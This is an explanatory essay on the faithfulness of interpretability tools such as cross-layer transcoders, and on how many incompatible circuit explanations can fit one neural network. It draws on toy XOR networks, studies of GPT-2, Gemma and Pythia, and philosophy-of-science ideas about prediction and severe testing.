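Olah also gives a reason to think that a transcoder's mechanism can't be too far from the network's. Each transcoder has to predict the network's real activations after a single nonlinear step. Similarly, two sorting programs that held the same list after every step would probably be the same program. Insertion sort and merge sort, by contrast, hold different lists halfway through. The datapoint feature shows that a transcoder can still go wrong within one step, but the errors can't grow into an entirely different algorithm spread over many layers.

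The argument is much weaker for CLTs. A CLT also has to match the output of every MLP, but its features can write directly to later layers, so it can produce the right result for a later step without using the earlier one. Similarly, a sorting program could print every list that insertion sort goes through but calculate each one afresh from the original list.

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, found a CLT that does this. They published the work on the online forum LessWrong in February 2026 and later at the machine-learning conference ICML. They set the weights of a small network by hand so that it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each input is +1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

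$$\begin{aligned} e &= \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), & f &= \text{ReLU}(b-a-1),\\ g &= \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), & h &= \text{ReLU}(d-c-1). \end{aligned}$$

One of $e$ and $f$ is 1 if $a$ and $b$ differ, and both are 0 otherwise. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer has a single neuron,

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1),$$

which is 1 only if both pairs differ. For instance, if $a$ and $c$ are true and $b$ and $d$ are false, then $e = g = 1$ and $i = 1$. If $d$ becomes true as well, $g$ drops to 0 and so does $i$. The four inputs and five neurons each have their own direction in the residual stream, so nothing is in superposition.

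Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly, yet none of its second-layer features ever fired. Eight first-layer features computed both layers' outputs, including $i$, which they calculated directly from $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. For comparison, they also trained per-layer transcoders, which have a separate transcoder for each layer and can't write to later layers. These also reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly, but their second layer read $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ and fired only when the whole expression was true, as the network's second layer does.

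We can see how one step is enough by building a tidier version of the shortcut. The expression is true for four of the 16 inputs, and we can give each of them its own feature. One is

$$\text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3),$$

which is 1 if $a$ and $c$ are true and $b$ and $d$ are false, and 0 for the other 15 inputs. The other three features swap $a$ with $b$, $c$ with $d$, or both. Their sum equals $i$ on every input. Four more features can copy $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, which completes the surrogate.

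Nothing in this version cancels. In the CLT that Lange and colleagues trained, some features fire on inputs where the expression is false and others offset them, but this version shows that such cancellation isn't necessary. Each MLP output is exactly right, so there are no compensating errors and the cross term is zero. The surrogate also passes the single-correction test, because every output stays correct if we restore either the original first layer or the original second layer. The surrogate is wrong only about where $i$ comes from.

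An intervention does reveal the mistake. If we set $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ to zero before the second layer on an input for which the expression is true, $i$ becomes $\text{ReLU}(0-1) = 0$ in the network. In the surrogate, $i$ is still 1, because the features that produce it don't depend on those four values.

### Why extra decoders cost so little

The sparsity penalty treats a feature that writes to many layers leniently. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues use, an active feature costs

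$$\lambda \tanh\left(c\,\lVert W\rVert\, a\right),$$

where $a$ is its activation, $c$ is a constant, and $W$ is a single long vector made by joining all the feature's decoder vectors, one for each layer it writes to. If a feature writes to $N$ layers with equal strength, the length of $W$ grows only as $\sqrt{N}$. Writing to four layers doubles the length, whereas four separate features would have four times the total length.

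The tanh further reduces the added penalty for writing to more layers, because it never exceeds 1. Suppose the number inside the brackets is 2 for a feature that writes to one layer. Its penalty is 0.96, in units of $\lambda$. If it writes equally strongly to three more layers, the number becomes 4 and the penalty rises to 0.999. A separate feature at a later layer would add another 0.96. An active feature can therefore write to later layers with almost no added penalty.

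Lange and colleagues conclude that the sparsity penalty pushes CLTs towards shallow explanations. This is plausible for a large model, but their own network doesn't show it very clearly. On average, only 1.25 of its five neurons are active per input, while their CLT used about two features. A CLT that copied the five neurons could therefore have been sparser than theirs, if it could also add a constant offset to its outputs. So the experiment shows that training can lead a CLT to a one-step account, but not that the sparsity penalty alone causes this.

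Lange and colleagues suggest measuring the length of each decoder vector separately and adding the lengths, so that writing to four layers would be penalized as much as using four features. One reader replied that a similar change to CLTs for the open model Qwen 3 made little difference to how active features were spread over the layers. The tanh may be part of the reason, because it flattens the penalty on a strongly active feature however we measure the length. Lange and colleagues also suggest letting each feature write only to the next few layers, which would prevent the longest jumps, but they haven't tested this.

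### Signs of the same problem in language models

Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed that CLTs shorten a network's apparent chains of computation. When they traced a single prompt with both kinds of surrogate, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps long with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer transcoders showed a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, while the CLT had Copenhagen features only at layer 1. It is reasonable to count a feature once if several layers merely amplify it, and Ameisen and colleagues developed CLTs for this reason. But the per-layer transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the CLT leaves out. If the network really does this, the CLT is unfaithful.

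Lange and colleagues therefore distinguish repetition from a genuine sequence of steps. If the direction a layer writes and the direction a later layer computes from it are roughly perpendicular, as $e$ and $i$ are in the toy network, the later layer has computed something new.

They looked for signs of collapsed steps in two language models. For GPT-2 small, they trained a CLT and per-layer transcoders in matching ways. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. For Gemma-2-2B, they used existing surrogates and traced which layers contributed to the most likely next token on a few dozen prompts. The contributions built up steadily through the network with per-layer transcoders, but nearly all of them came from the first two layers with the CLT.

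CLTs that skipped intermediate steps would produce this pattern, but a faithful CLT could too. If many features persist through the network, the CLT should record each one once, where it first appears, which shifts activity towards the early layers. In the Gemma comparison, different teams trained the two surrogates, so other differences in training may also have contributed.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also studied two open cross-layer transcoders, one for Gemma 2 2B and one for Llama 3.2 1B. They found that the more a feature writes to later layers, the less it resembles any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as a preliminary sign that the connections across layers are unfaithful. But a feature that several layers compute together wouldn't resemble a single neuron either, so the correlation doesn't show which explanation is right.

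There is also some evidence in favour of CLTs. In *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire applied them to GPT-2 small on a task that other researchers had already analysed, in which the model has to produce a larger number. Goodfire concluded that CLTs can find interesting structure in language models, but saw hints that they break the mechanism down differently from the earlier analysis.

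Lange and colleagues' most detailed case is how Gemma-2-2B completes the MIT licence, a short text included with a lot of software. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell" with near certainty. The per-layer transcoders showed two groups of features behind this prediction. One promotes forms of "sell", and the other fires on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. On this account, the model mostly uses its general knowledge of language and adds a small correction from memory.

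Lange and colleagues found that the CLT had a group that promotes "sell" but no counterpart to the group for verb lists. Its features connected mainly to features in the first two layers that identify particular tokens or fire all the time. If this account is right, the model has simply memorised the licence.

To test whether the verb-list features were specific to the licence, Lange and colleagues generated 20 other prompts containing lists of verbs and 20 without. The features fired on 11 of the prompts with lists and none of those without. Suppressing the features changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a made-up licence.

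This shows that the features respond to something general and that changing them affects the model's output, but not that the model relies on them when it recites the real licence. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT could be right about this case and the per-layer transcoders could have invented the intermediate step. They could tell which surrogate was wrong in the toy network because they knew its true circuit, but here they know only that the two disagree. One reader objected that the case shows only that this CLT missed one feature. Lange replied that missing middle-layer features was exactly the problem, and that the team was working on more cases.

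### Does it matter if the outputs never differ?

Another reader asked for inputs on which the CLT's outputs were very different from the toy network's, and suggested trying numbers other than +1 and −1. This reader thought unfaithfulness matters only if it leads a circuit to make wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs.

If we try this on the tidy version of the shortcut, it matches the network for every combination of values between −1 and 1, not only on the 16 inputs. Outside that range, the two can disagree. For $a = 1.5$, $b = -1.5$ and $c = d = 1$, the network has $e = 2$ and outputs $i = 1$. This is the wrong answer to the logical question, since $c$ and $d$ are equal. All four features in the shortcut stay at zero, so it predicts 0 and fails to predict the network's mistake.

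The reader's test therefore works here only if the inputs go beyond the range of the original data. A researcher who tried thousands of random values between −1 and 1 would have found perfect agreement and might have concluded that the shortcut was faithful.

Lange agreed that a faithful surrogate should behave like the network on other data, and thought this might be worth testing on real language models. But Lange thinks faithfulness requires more than matching the network's outputs on unfamiliar inputs. Two networks could both multiply any two numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their outputs would always match, but an accurate description of how one multiplies would be false of the other.

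Lange is right that the two properties differ. One reason the difference matters, even if it never affects an output, is that people want to use circuits for more than predicting outputs. Lange and colleagues mention checking whether a model carries out the intermediate steps of a calculation, or whether its written reasoning reflects what it computes. A surrogate that skips those steps can't be used to check such things, however well it predicts.

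Another answer is that people also change networks. In the CLT, $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ have no effect on $i$, so someone who trusted it could remove all four neurons and expect $i$ to stay the same. But removing them from the network would make $i$ 0 on all 16 inputs.

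## How many incompatible explanations fit the same network

Lange and colleagues had two surrogates that gave different accounts of how Gemma-2-2B completes a licence, and they couldn't tell which account was right. When researchers have studied networks small enough to check every candidate explanation, they have found thousands that pass the usual tests.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data could in principle determine it. If $y = (a+b)x$, measurements of $x$ and $y$ determine $a+b$, but no number of them will determine $a$ and $b$ separately. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that satisfies the chosen tests. Identifiability depends on the tests as well as the network, so a stricter test can make an explanation identifiable when a looser one didn't.

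### When two explanations conflict

Two different explanations can both be true. For example, "it sorts the two halves and then merges them" and a line-by-line account can describe the same program at different levels. Explanations are incompatible only if they can't both be true of the same network, which in practice means that they predict different internal states or different effects of some intervention.

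Consider a network that computes XOR, with inputs $a$ and $b$ that are each 0 or 1. It has four neurons:

$$\begin{aligned} h_1 &= \text{ReLU}(a+b), & h_2 &= \text{ReLU}(a+b-1),\\ h_3 &= \text{ReLU}(a-b), & h_4 &= \text{ReLU}(b-a). \end{aligned}$$

Its output is $y = h_1 - 2h_2 + h_3 + h_4$, and an output above 0.5 means "true". The output is 2 if the inputs differ and 0 if they are the same.

If we keep only $h_1$ and $h_2$, the network still correctly outputs 1 if the inputs differ and 0 otherwise. This circuit computes "at least one, but not both". Keeping only $h_3$ and $h_4$ also gives the right answer for every input, but this circuit computes "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The two circuits share no neurons. Of the 16 subsets of the four neurons, six answer correctly on all four inputs.

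Both circuits are really in the network, so the two explanations conflict only if each is taken as the whole mechanism. In that case, the explanation based on $h_1$ and $h_2$ implies that removing those two neurons will destroy the behaviour, while the explanation based on $h_3$ and $h_4$ implies that removing $h_1$ and $h_2$ will change nothing. The answers in fact stay correct whichever pair we remove, so both explanations are false as complete accounts.

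Other explanations differ only in wording, so no experiment could distinguish them. For example, we can say that $h_1$ represents OR, with activity meaning "true", or that it represents "neither", with activity meaning "false".

### Counting every explanation of a small network

In 2025 Maxime Méloux, Silviu Maniu and two colleagues counted the incompatible explanations that fit very small multilayer perceptrons trained on Boolean functions such as XOR. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, call this work the most systematic demonstration that a network's behaviour can have several valid explanations. Méloux's team examined two strategies that interpretability researchers use.

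One way to explain a network is to find a circuit and then work out what algorithm it carries out. Researchers listed the possible circuits by removing neurons and connections in different combinations, and kept those that gave the right answer on every input. One XOR network had 85 such circuits.

They then looked for ways to read each circuit as a set of logic gates. A reading divides each neuron's activations into 0s and 1s. It is valid if every neuron then behaves like a logic gate acting on its inputs. The perfect circuits had an average of 535.8 valid readings each, or about 45,500 circuit-reading pairs in total.

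The other strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. The team took two candidate algorithms for XOR and assigned their intermediate values to groups of neurons in every way they could. They tested each mapping with interchange interventions, checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Across the two algorithms, 159 mappings passed every time. So the problem also affects tests that intervene inside the network, not only those that compare outputs.

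As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 for the strategy that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts with algorithms. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the counts, perhaps because the tasks compete for the same neurons and leave fewer of them redundant. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up on similar networks, also found many more equivalent circuits in wider layers, and more redundancy when the task was simpler.

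These numbers probably overstate how many explanations conflict. Four of the six perfect subsets in the four-neuron example add neurons to a smaller perfect circuit, and some of the 85 circuits may do the same. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 on a neuron also produces a new interpretation, but the two interpretations agree about what the network does.

It is also hard to know what the counts mean for a language model. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a circuit that answered at random would get all four right one time in 16. A language model has to choose among tens of thousands of tokens across a huge variety of texts, and very few wrong explanations could match it on all of them. But it also has far more parts from which to build a wrong explanation. The counts' growth with network width is worrying, though the team did not make the test correspondingly harder for wider networks.

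### Nearly disjoint circuits in a language model

GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges and so about $2^{32{,}500}$ possible sets of edges, which is too many to list every circuit. Researchers can instead search for circuits that are as different as possible. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this for Kevin Wang and colleagues' task of choosing between two names. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

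They found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that each gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every test prompt when all other edges were set to zero. The circuits shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of their combined total. Even without the penalty, the circuits from 20 searches with different random starts had only 20 edges in common, although their average accuracy was 99.95%.

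Chen and colleagues attribute this to adding up many small contributions. Suppose 30 edges each add some amount to the difference between two logits, and a circuit keeps 15 of them. There are about 155 million such circuits. If we can distinguish only 1,000 values of the total, more than 155,000 circuits must have the same value. The sign of the difference alone determines which name the model chooses, so even totals that are some distance apart can give the same answer.

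If this is right, comparing more of the output should leave fewer coincidences. Three output quantities instead of one would give a billion distinguishable combinations of values, so 155 million circuits could all have different ones. Another result in the same paper fits this. When Chen and colleagues used a different search method and rewarded only the right choice of name, the least similar pair of circuits had 6% of their edges in common. When they rewarded matching the model's whole probability distribution, this rose to 34%.

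Chen and colleagues' experiments don't quite support their further claim that these circuits are alternative mechanisms, all active when the model runs normally. Removing the first circuit from GPT-2 leaves over 90% of the second circuit's edges in place, yet accuracy drops to 46%, which is no better than guessing. So the second circuit works by itself but not alongside the rest of what remains. The search rewarded circuits whose removal breaks the behaviour, which partly explains the drop. Even so, a circuit's success in isolation is poor evidence that the intact model uses it. Choosing which of 32,500 edges to keep is also a form of training, so it may create a working mechanism instead of finding one that was already there.

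### One model analysed in 15,840 ways

Most researchers don't try to find different circuits, but they may still find them by making different reasonable choices. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, analysed GPT-2 small on the same two-name task with 15,840 combinations of settings. The settings were the discovery method, the type of ablation, the altered prompts that supply replacement activations, the score, the threshold that determines a circuit's size, the form of the prompts and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation. Mahale pre-registered the study, committing to the settings and decision rules before the main run.

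A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, such as that the behaviour depends mainly on early layers and is spread over many components. Of the 15,840 settings, 7,561 produced a circuit. Two of these settings chosen at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, from 41% of the settings, placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers, while the second most common, from 28%, placed it mainly in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges.

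Agreeing on one choice in advance doesn't help much. The choice of score matters most, but even if everyone used the same score, statements would still differ in 59.4% of pairs.

Much of the disagreement is about size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and removed size from the statement, leaving just the choice between early, middle and late layers, 27.1% of pairs still differed. Small circuits differed much more often than large ones. All the circuits with 5,000 edges or more led to the same statement. At each size of 2,000 edges or fewer, between 34% and 58% of pairs differed, though this comparison used statements that still included a size category.

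The circuits do contain information about the model. With size held fixed, statements based on them differed in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for random sets of edges. (Without this control, the random circuits seem more stable, but only because a large random circuit touches every component and so always produces the same statement.)

Mahale studied one model and one task, and says the results support no conclusions about larger models. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports that even equally accurate networks of the same architecture can need circuits of different sizes, so another network might well give different figures. Mahale has pre-registered a replication on another model, Pythia-160m, but had not run it when the paper appeared. Another problem is that over half of the settings produced no circuit. The losses were uneven, so one of the four scores accounts for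 52% of the remaining circuits instead of the planned 25%.

The statements are also rather crude. Chen and colleagues found a three-edge circuit that chose the right name 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input to the first MLP, then to an attention head in the second-to-last layer, and then to the output. If we have to call this path mainly "early" or "late", a small change in the edges we include could reverse the description. Some of Mahale's contradictions may therefore be disagreements about emphasis. They would still matter to a regulator who received two reports on the same system, one pointing to the early layers and the other to the late ones.

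### Different circuits, perhaps one computation

Makou and colleagues object to counting circuits for a more fundamental reason. They argue that different sets of edges can be samples of the same computation, so finding different circuits doesn't show that there are different mechanisms.

Makou and colleagues tested this on five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy from earlier in the text, so after A B C D … A B C, the right answer is D. The researchers searched for circuits separately in four bands of token frequency, from rare to common, and on a mixture. Three searches per condition in each model gave 75 circuits. In the largest model, circuits for different bands shared only 37% of their edges on average. These differences could easily look like specialised machinery for rare words.

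They then took the edges that the search had selected for only one band, added them to the edges common to all conditions, and measured the gain in accuracy. The gain on the other bands was 81% to 97% as large as on the band the edges came from. In every model except the smallest, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. Repeating the search within a single band also produced different edges that worked equally well.

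This variation comes partly from noise in the measurements. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that a component's measured effect varies a lot from input to input, and that discovery methods amplify this variation. If two edges perform nearly the same function, a small fluctuation can determine which one the method keeps.

Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention and using the table depended on the MLPs. In those models, the parts of the circuit specific to one rule did not help with the other.

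This is good evidence that the frequency bands don't have separate mechanisms, but weaker evidence that all the circuits take the same steps, because testing transfer between bands still only compares outputs, though on a wider range of inputs. Makou and colleagues also swapped activations between bands and found that the output followed the swapped activations at least 94% of the time in the four larger models. But this worked best in the later layers, often the last or nearly the last, where the activations may already contain the answer. Circuits that take different steps could still have similar activations there, just as insertion sort and merge sort hold very similar lists shortly before they finish.

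In reply, Mahale tested whether circuits succeed on the same prompts. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60% of prompts. But Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015, so knowing which prompts one circuit got right barely helps predict which ones another got right. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

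Part of this result comes from circuits that barely work. Average accuracy rose from 51% to 95% as circuits got larger, and a third of Mahale's circuits had only ten edges. Two circuits that perform close to chance will have a kappa near zero whatever mechanism they came from. But kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, so poor circuits can't be the whole explanation.

The same check raises doubts about how Makou and colleagues interpret their results. They report that pairs of circuits in the four larger models agreed on 78% to 93% of examples, and take this as a sign that the averages hide no systematic differences. But if two circuits are each right 88% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on $0.88^2 + 0.12^2$, or 79%, of examples. At 96% accuracy, they will agree on 92%. The circuits in these models had average accuracies in this range, so kappa might be close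 to zero for them too.

A low kappa doesn't prove that there are different mechanisms either. Two circuits could omit different parts of the same redundant mechanism and therefore fail on different prompts. So Makou and colleagues are right that circuits with different edges may perform the same computation, but Mahale is also right that we can't infer this from similar accuracy. Makou and colleagues mostly kept the discovery method fixed and changed the inputs, whereas most of Mahale's variation came from the analyst's choices, so the variation could be harmless in one study and serious in the other.

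### Can simplicity choose?

When several explanations fit, scientists often prefer the simplest. Méloux's team found that this doesn't narrow the choice to one explanation. One reason is that explanations can tie for simplest. In the four-neuron network, the circuits $h_1, h_2$ and $h_3, h_4$ are equally small, and no smaller circuit works.

"Smallest" is itself ambiguous. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines four kinds of minimal circuit and shows that they differ, using a toy network that combines five components by XOR. Component $v_1$ gives the right answer alone, and $v_2$ and $v_3$ always cancel. A circuit made of $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ is minimal in the sense that removing any one component breaks it. But it isn't minimal in the stricter sense that no smaller part of it works, because we can remove $v_2$ and $v_3$ together and still get the right answer.

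Even if one explanation were the simplest, we would need a reason to think that the network is simple in that way. Ordinary training rewards correct predictions and doesn't directly reward using few components. The four-neuron network uses all four of its neurons, so preferring the smallest circuit would mislead us. Researchers could instead train networks to be sparse, but the follow-up on small networks found that training for sparsity was only weakly correlated with having a unique explanation.

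### Is a unique explanation necessary?

Méloux's team also consider the reply that an explanation may not need to be unique. If it lets us predict and control a network, it may not matter that other explanations would do so equally well, though it does matter if we want to understand the network.

Even an explanation that predicts well can be useless for control, as with the CLT that skipped a step. For example, removing $h_1$ and $h_2$ from the four-neuron network doesn't disable XOR. This is a concern for safety work that aims to remove dangerous abilities, because disabling one mechanism for an ability doesn't show that the network has lost it.

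A more modest approach is to believe only what the passing explanations have in common. Makou and colleagues recommend running the search at least three times and keeping the edges that most runs select. This removes some noise, but it can't remove a bias that all the runs share. It also requires the results to overlap, and those from Chen and colleagues' 20 searches had almost no overlap.

### From counts to the chance of a false match

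The counts combine the two quantities in the earlier Bayes calculation, the base rate and the rate of false successes. Suppose there are $M$ equally likely candidate explanations, exactly one of which is right, and a wrong one passes the test with probability $f$. The right one always passes, so the chance that a given explanation is right if it passes is about

$$\frac{1}{1 + (M-1)f}.$$

The term $(M-1)f$ is the expected number of wrong explanations that pass. With a million candidates and a test that rejects 99.99% of the wrong ones, about 100 wrong ones pass. Even after such a selective test, an explanation that passes has only about a 1% chance of being right. If at most one of the XOR network's 85 perfect circuits is the complete mechanism, their average chance of being it is at most 1/85, or about 1.2%.

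If only one in 1,000 of the remaining wrong explanations passed a further test, the expected number of wrong ones would drop from 100 to 0.1, and the chance that a passing explanation is right would rise to about 91%. But the new test must be able to reject explanations that passed the old one. More test prompts can't distinguish between two circuits that give the right answer on every input, as both pairs do in the four-neuron network.

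The value of $(M-1)f$ also depends on what we want to claim, because we should count only the explanations that are incompatible with that claim. If the claim is that a particular neuron computes OR, circuits that differ only in a redundant edge are not rivals. A vague claim usually has fewer rivals than a detailed one. But in Mahale's study, even a choice as vague as early, middle or late layers split the circuits almost evenly between early and late, with 48% pointing to early layers and 44% to late ones.

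## Predictions that were built in and predictions that could have failed

To rule out explanations that have passed one test, researchers need another that wrong explanations would probably fail. A surrogate's match with its own training data is a poor test, because training would make many wrong surrogates match well too. Philosophers of science have the same worry about theories built to fit known facts.

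### Fitting facts and predicting them

In 1857 the naturalist Philip Gosse tried to reconcile fossils with a recent creation by supposing that God had made the rocks with the fossils already inside. This idea fits every fossil ever found, but the fossils don't support it, because it would have fit any other fossils just as well.

The philosopher John Worrall uses Gosse's idea to show that fitting the evidence isn't enough. On Worrall's account, a fact supports a theory only if scientists didn't use it to build the theory. A correct prediction of such a fact is use-novel, while building a fact into the theory is accommodation. A prediction can be use-novel even if people already knew the fact. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit rotates slightly faster than Newton's theory allows, but general relativity still deserved credit for giving the right amount, because it had no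 free number that Einstein could adjust to match the observations. Worrall also argues that the judges who gave Fresnel a prize in 1819 were no more impressed by the bright spot, which was new to them, than by his account of diffraction patterns they already knew.

A fact used to set a theory's parameter can still be evidence for the parameter's value. The wave theory of light doesn't determine the wavelength of a sodium lamp's yellow light, but a physicist can calculate it from the spacing of the bright and dark fringes in one experiment. If light is a wave, the spacing is excellent evidence for that wavelength. It is hardly evidence that light is a wave, because the physicist could have fitted many other spacings by choosing a different wavelength. The wave theory gains support if the same wavelength also gives the right spacing in a different kind of experiment.

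Training a transcoder is like measuring the wavelength, except that it sets millions of numbers instead of one. A low training error is good evidence for choosing these weights over other weights for the same transcoder. It is much weaker evidence that the MLP computes with sparse features, because training might have reached a similar error even if the MLP didn't.

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, explain why predicting new data often supports a theory more than fitting known data does. A polynomial with ten coefficients can pass through any ten points on a graph, noise included, and miss the eleventh badly. If a scientist builds a theory from half the data and correctly predicts the other half, the success is evidence that the theory hasn't overfitted. A scientist who used all the data may have avoided overfitting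 too, but the fit alone doesn't show it. Prediction loses this advantage if we already know that the scientist guarded against overfitting by other means.

Interpretability researchers test surrogates on new text to guard against overfitting. But a surrogate can get a network's steps wrong without overfitting, as the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) did when it skipped a step in Lange and colleagues' toy network.

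Deborah Mayo's account of severe testing covers both problems. A claim passes a severe test if the result agrees with the claim and probably wouldn't have agreed if the claim were false. In the earlier calculations, a test is severe if $f$, the chance that a wrong explanation passes, is small. Mayo doesn't think that using the data to build a claim is always a fault. A teacher who averages a class's exam scores builds a claim about the average entirely from the data, but the claim could hardly be wrong. Mayo judges a procedure by whether it would have exposed the error we are worried about. A match on new text severely tests the claim that a surrogate predicts the network's outputs on such text, but it may be a very weak test of a claim about the network's internal steps.

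### A match that cannot fail

Ameisen and colleagues present their results as attribution graphs, each of which describes the local replacement model for one prompt. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the CLT features active on the prompt, the possible outputs, and the CLT's errors. Each edge shows how much one node contributes to another.

This model's exact match with the original follows from the way the researchers correct it. Let $y$ be an MLP's real output on the prompt and $\hat y$ the CLT's prediction. The researchers add the difference back as a constant, so the layer outputs

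$$\hat y + (y - \hat y) = y.$$

Attention and normalisation are also held fixed, so every later layer receives exactly what it received in the original network, and the output is the same.

The error nodes absorb whatever the transcoders fail to capture (*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026), so the final output would match with any set of features. If the CLT predicts 4 where the MLP outputs 5, the error node supplies 1. If someone scrambled the features so that the CLT predicted −30, the error node would supply 35, and the final output would still match exactly. Every surrogate passes, so $f$ is 1 and the match is no evidence for the features.

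The error nodes still show how much the features leave out. Ameisen and colleagues calculate what share of the influence on the output goes back through features to the prompt's tokens rather than starting at an error node. In one example, the share was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders. Unlike the exact match, this score can be low. But it is calculated from the surrogate's connections, so it can't show whether the network has the same ones.

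Without the error terms, the best replacement model agreed with the original's top token on only half of the test prompts. But this success is use-novel, and it is more impressive than it may seem because the CLT wasn't trained for these conditions. During training it always received the network's real activations, whereas in the replacement model its later layers receive activations changed by its own earlier errors.

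Agreement can be much higher on narrower tasks. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on prompts from the tasks it studies. Ameisen and colleagues' test was harder because it left out the easy prompts. *DifFRACT* (2026) describes a similar experiment on the image generator FLUX.1, with transcoders in place of all 32 MLPs and no error terms. The images were recognisably the same as the original model's but not identical.

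All of this is far better than chance, but we need to know how often a surrogate with the wrong steps would do as well. Such a surrogate might even do better. Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs agreed with the original network more often than per-layer transcoders did, yet in Lange and colleagues' toy network the CLT skipped the intermediate step and the per-layer transcoders didn't. To validate their graphs, Ameisen and colleagues perturb the original network rather than rely on agreement.

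### Inputs unlike the training data

A surrogate is more likely to fail on inputs that differ from its training data. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with small two-layer transformers trained on sequences of nested brackets of 20 types. To predict the next closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open.

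They then simplified the second attention layer. In one version, they projected its queries and keys onto the few directions that varied most over 1,000 training sequences. Four directions were enough for nearly 100% agreement with the original network on new sequences whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On patterns that hadn't occurred, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. One likely reason is that the network needs some directions for unfamiliar patterns that it hardly uses on familiar ones, and keeping only the most variable directions removes them.

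Another simplification, which made each token attend only to the token with the highest attention score, erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original model on everything except brackets nested more deeply than in training. On those, the original was right only about 75% of the time and the simplified model did slightly better, so anyone using it to find the original's failures would have missed some.

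Friedman and colleagues also found that simplified models of a network trained on Java code were less faithful on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was larger for predictions that depend on one precise feature of the context, such as which bracket to close, than for predictions supported by many local clues.

*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) finds the same problem in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and transcoders. It tests both on GPT-2 small and Pythia-1.4B, using text from a different period, text from a different domain, and adversarial text. Faithfulness dropped least on text from a different period. The paper also proves an upper bound on the drop in faithfulness. The bound is proportional to the change in the activations' second moments, which describe how strongly the activations vary in each direction and how those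 variations go together. Researchers can therefore get a rough warning from the activations alone, before they compare any outputs.

Sampling more inputs can still miss the ones that matter. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes a stricter check for small circuits. It fits a small network to the circuit's behaviour, proposes a short program as the explanation, and uses a solver either to find an input in a stated range on which the small network and the program disagree or to prove that there is none. In a task about closing quotation marks, the solver found an input for which the program produced a double quote while the original circuit and the small network produced a single one.

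Comparing outputs can show, at most, that a surrogate matches the network on every input in the range. Merge sort would pass this check as a surrogate for insertion sort, because both return the same sorted list even though they sort it by different steps.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Another way to check whether a test could have failed is to run it on something that should fail. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some versions had the models' weights from before training. In others, they replaced each trained weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, and either replaced the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input)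 in the same way or kept the trained ones.

Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each SAE and used an automated test to score whether each feature has an understandable meaning. A language model reads passages on which the feature is active and writes a short explanation of the feature. A language model then reads passages with certain tokens marked and uses the explanation to judge whether the feature was active on those tokens.

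In many settings, especially in the larger models, the scores for the random networks were similar to those for the trained ones. The reconstruction scores were often similar too. The test can still give low scores. In a further control, a trained network received fresh random noise for every token, so the same word had a different vector each time it appeared, and the explanations did little better than guessing.

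The most convincing reply is that the random networks' features are trivial. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* suggests that most of these features respond to a single token, which makes them very easy to explain. Examples include features for "trainers", "papers" and "tasks". A random network preserves the differences between words, so an SAE can find a direction for each word.

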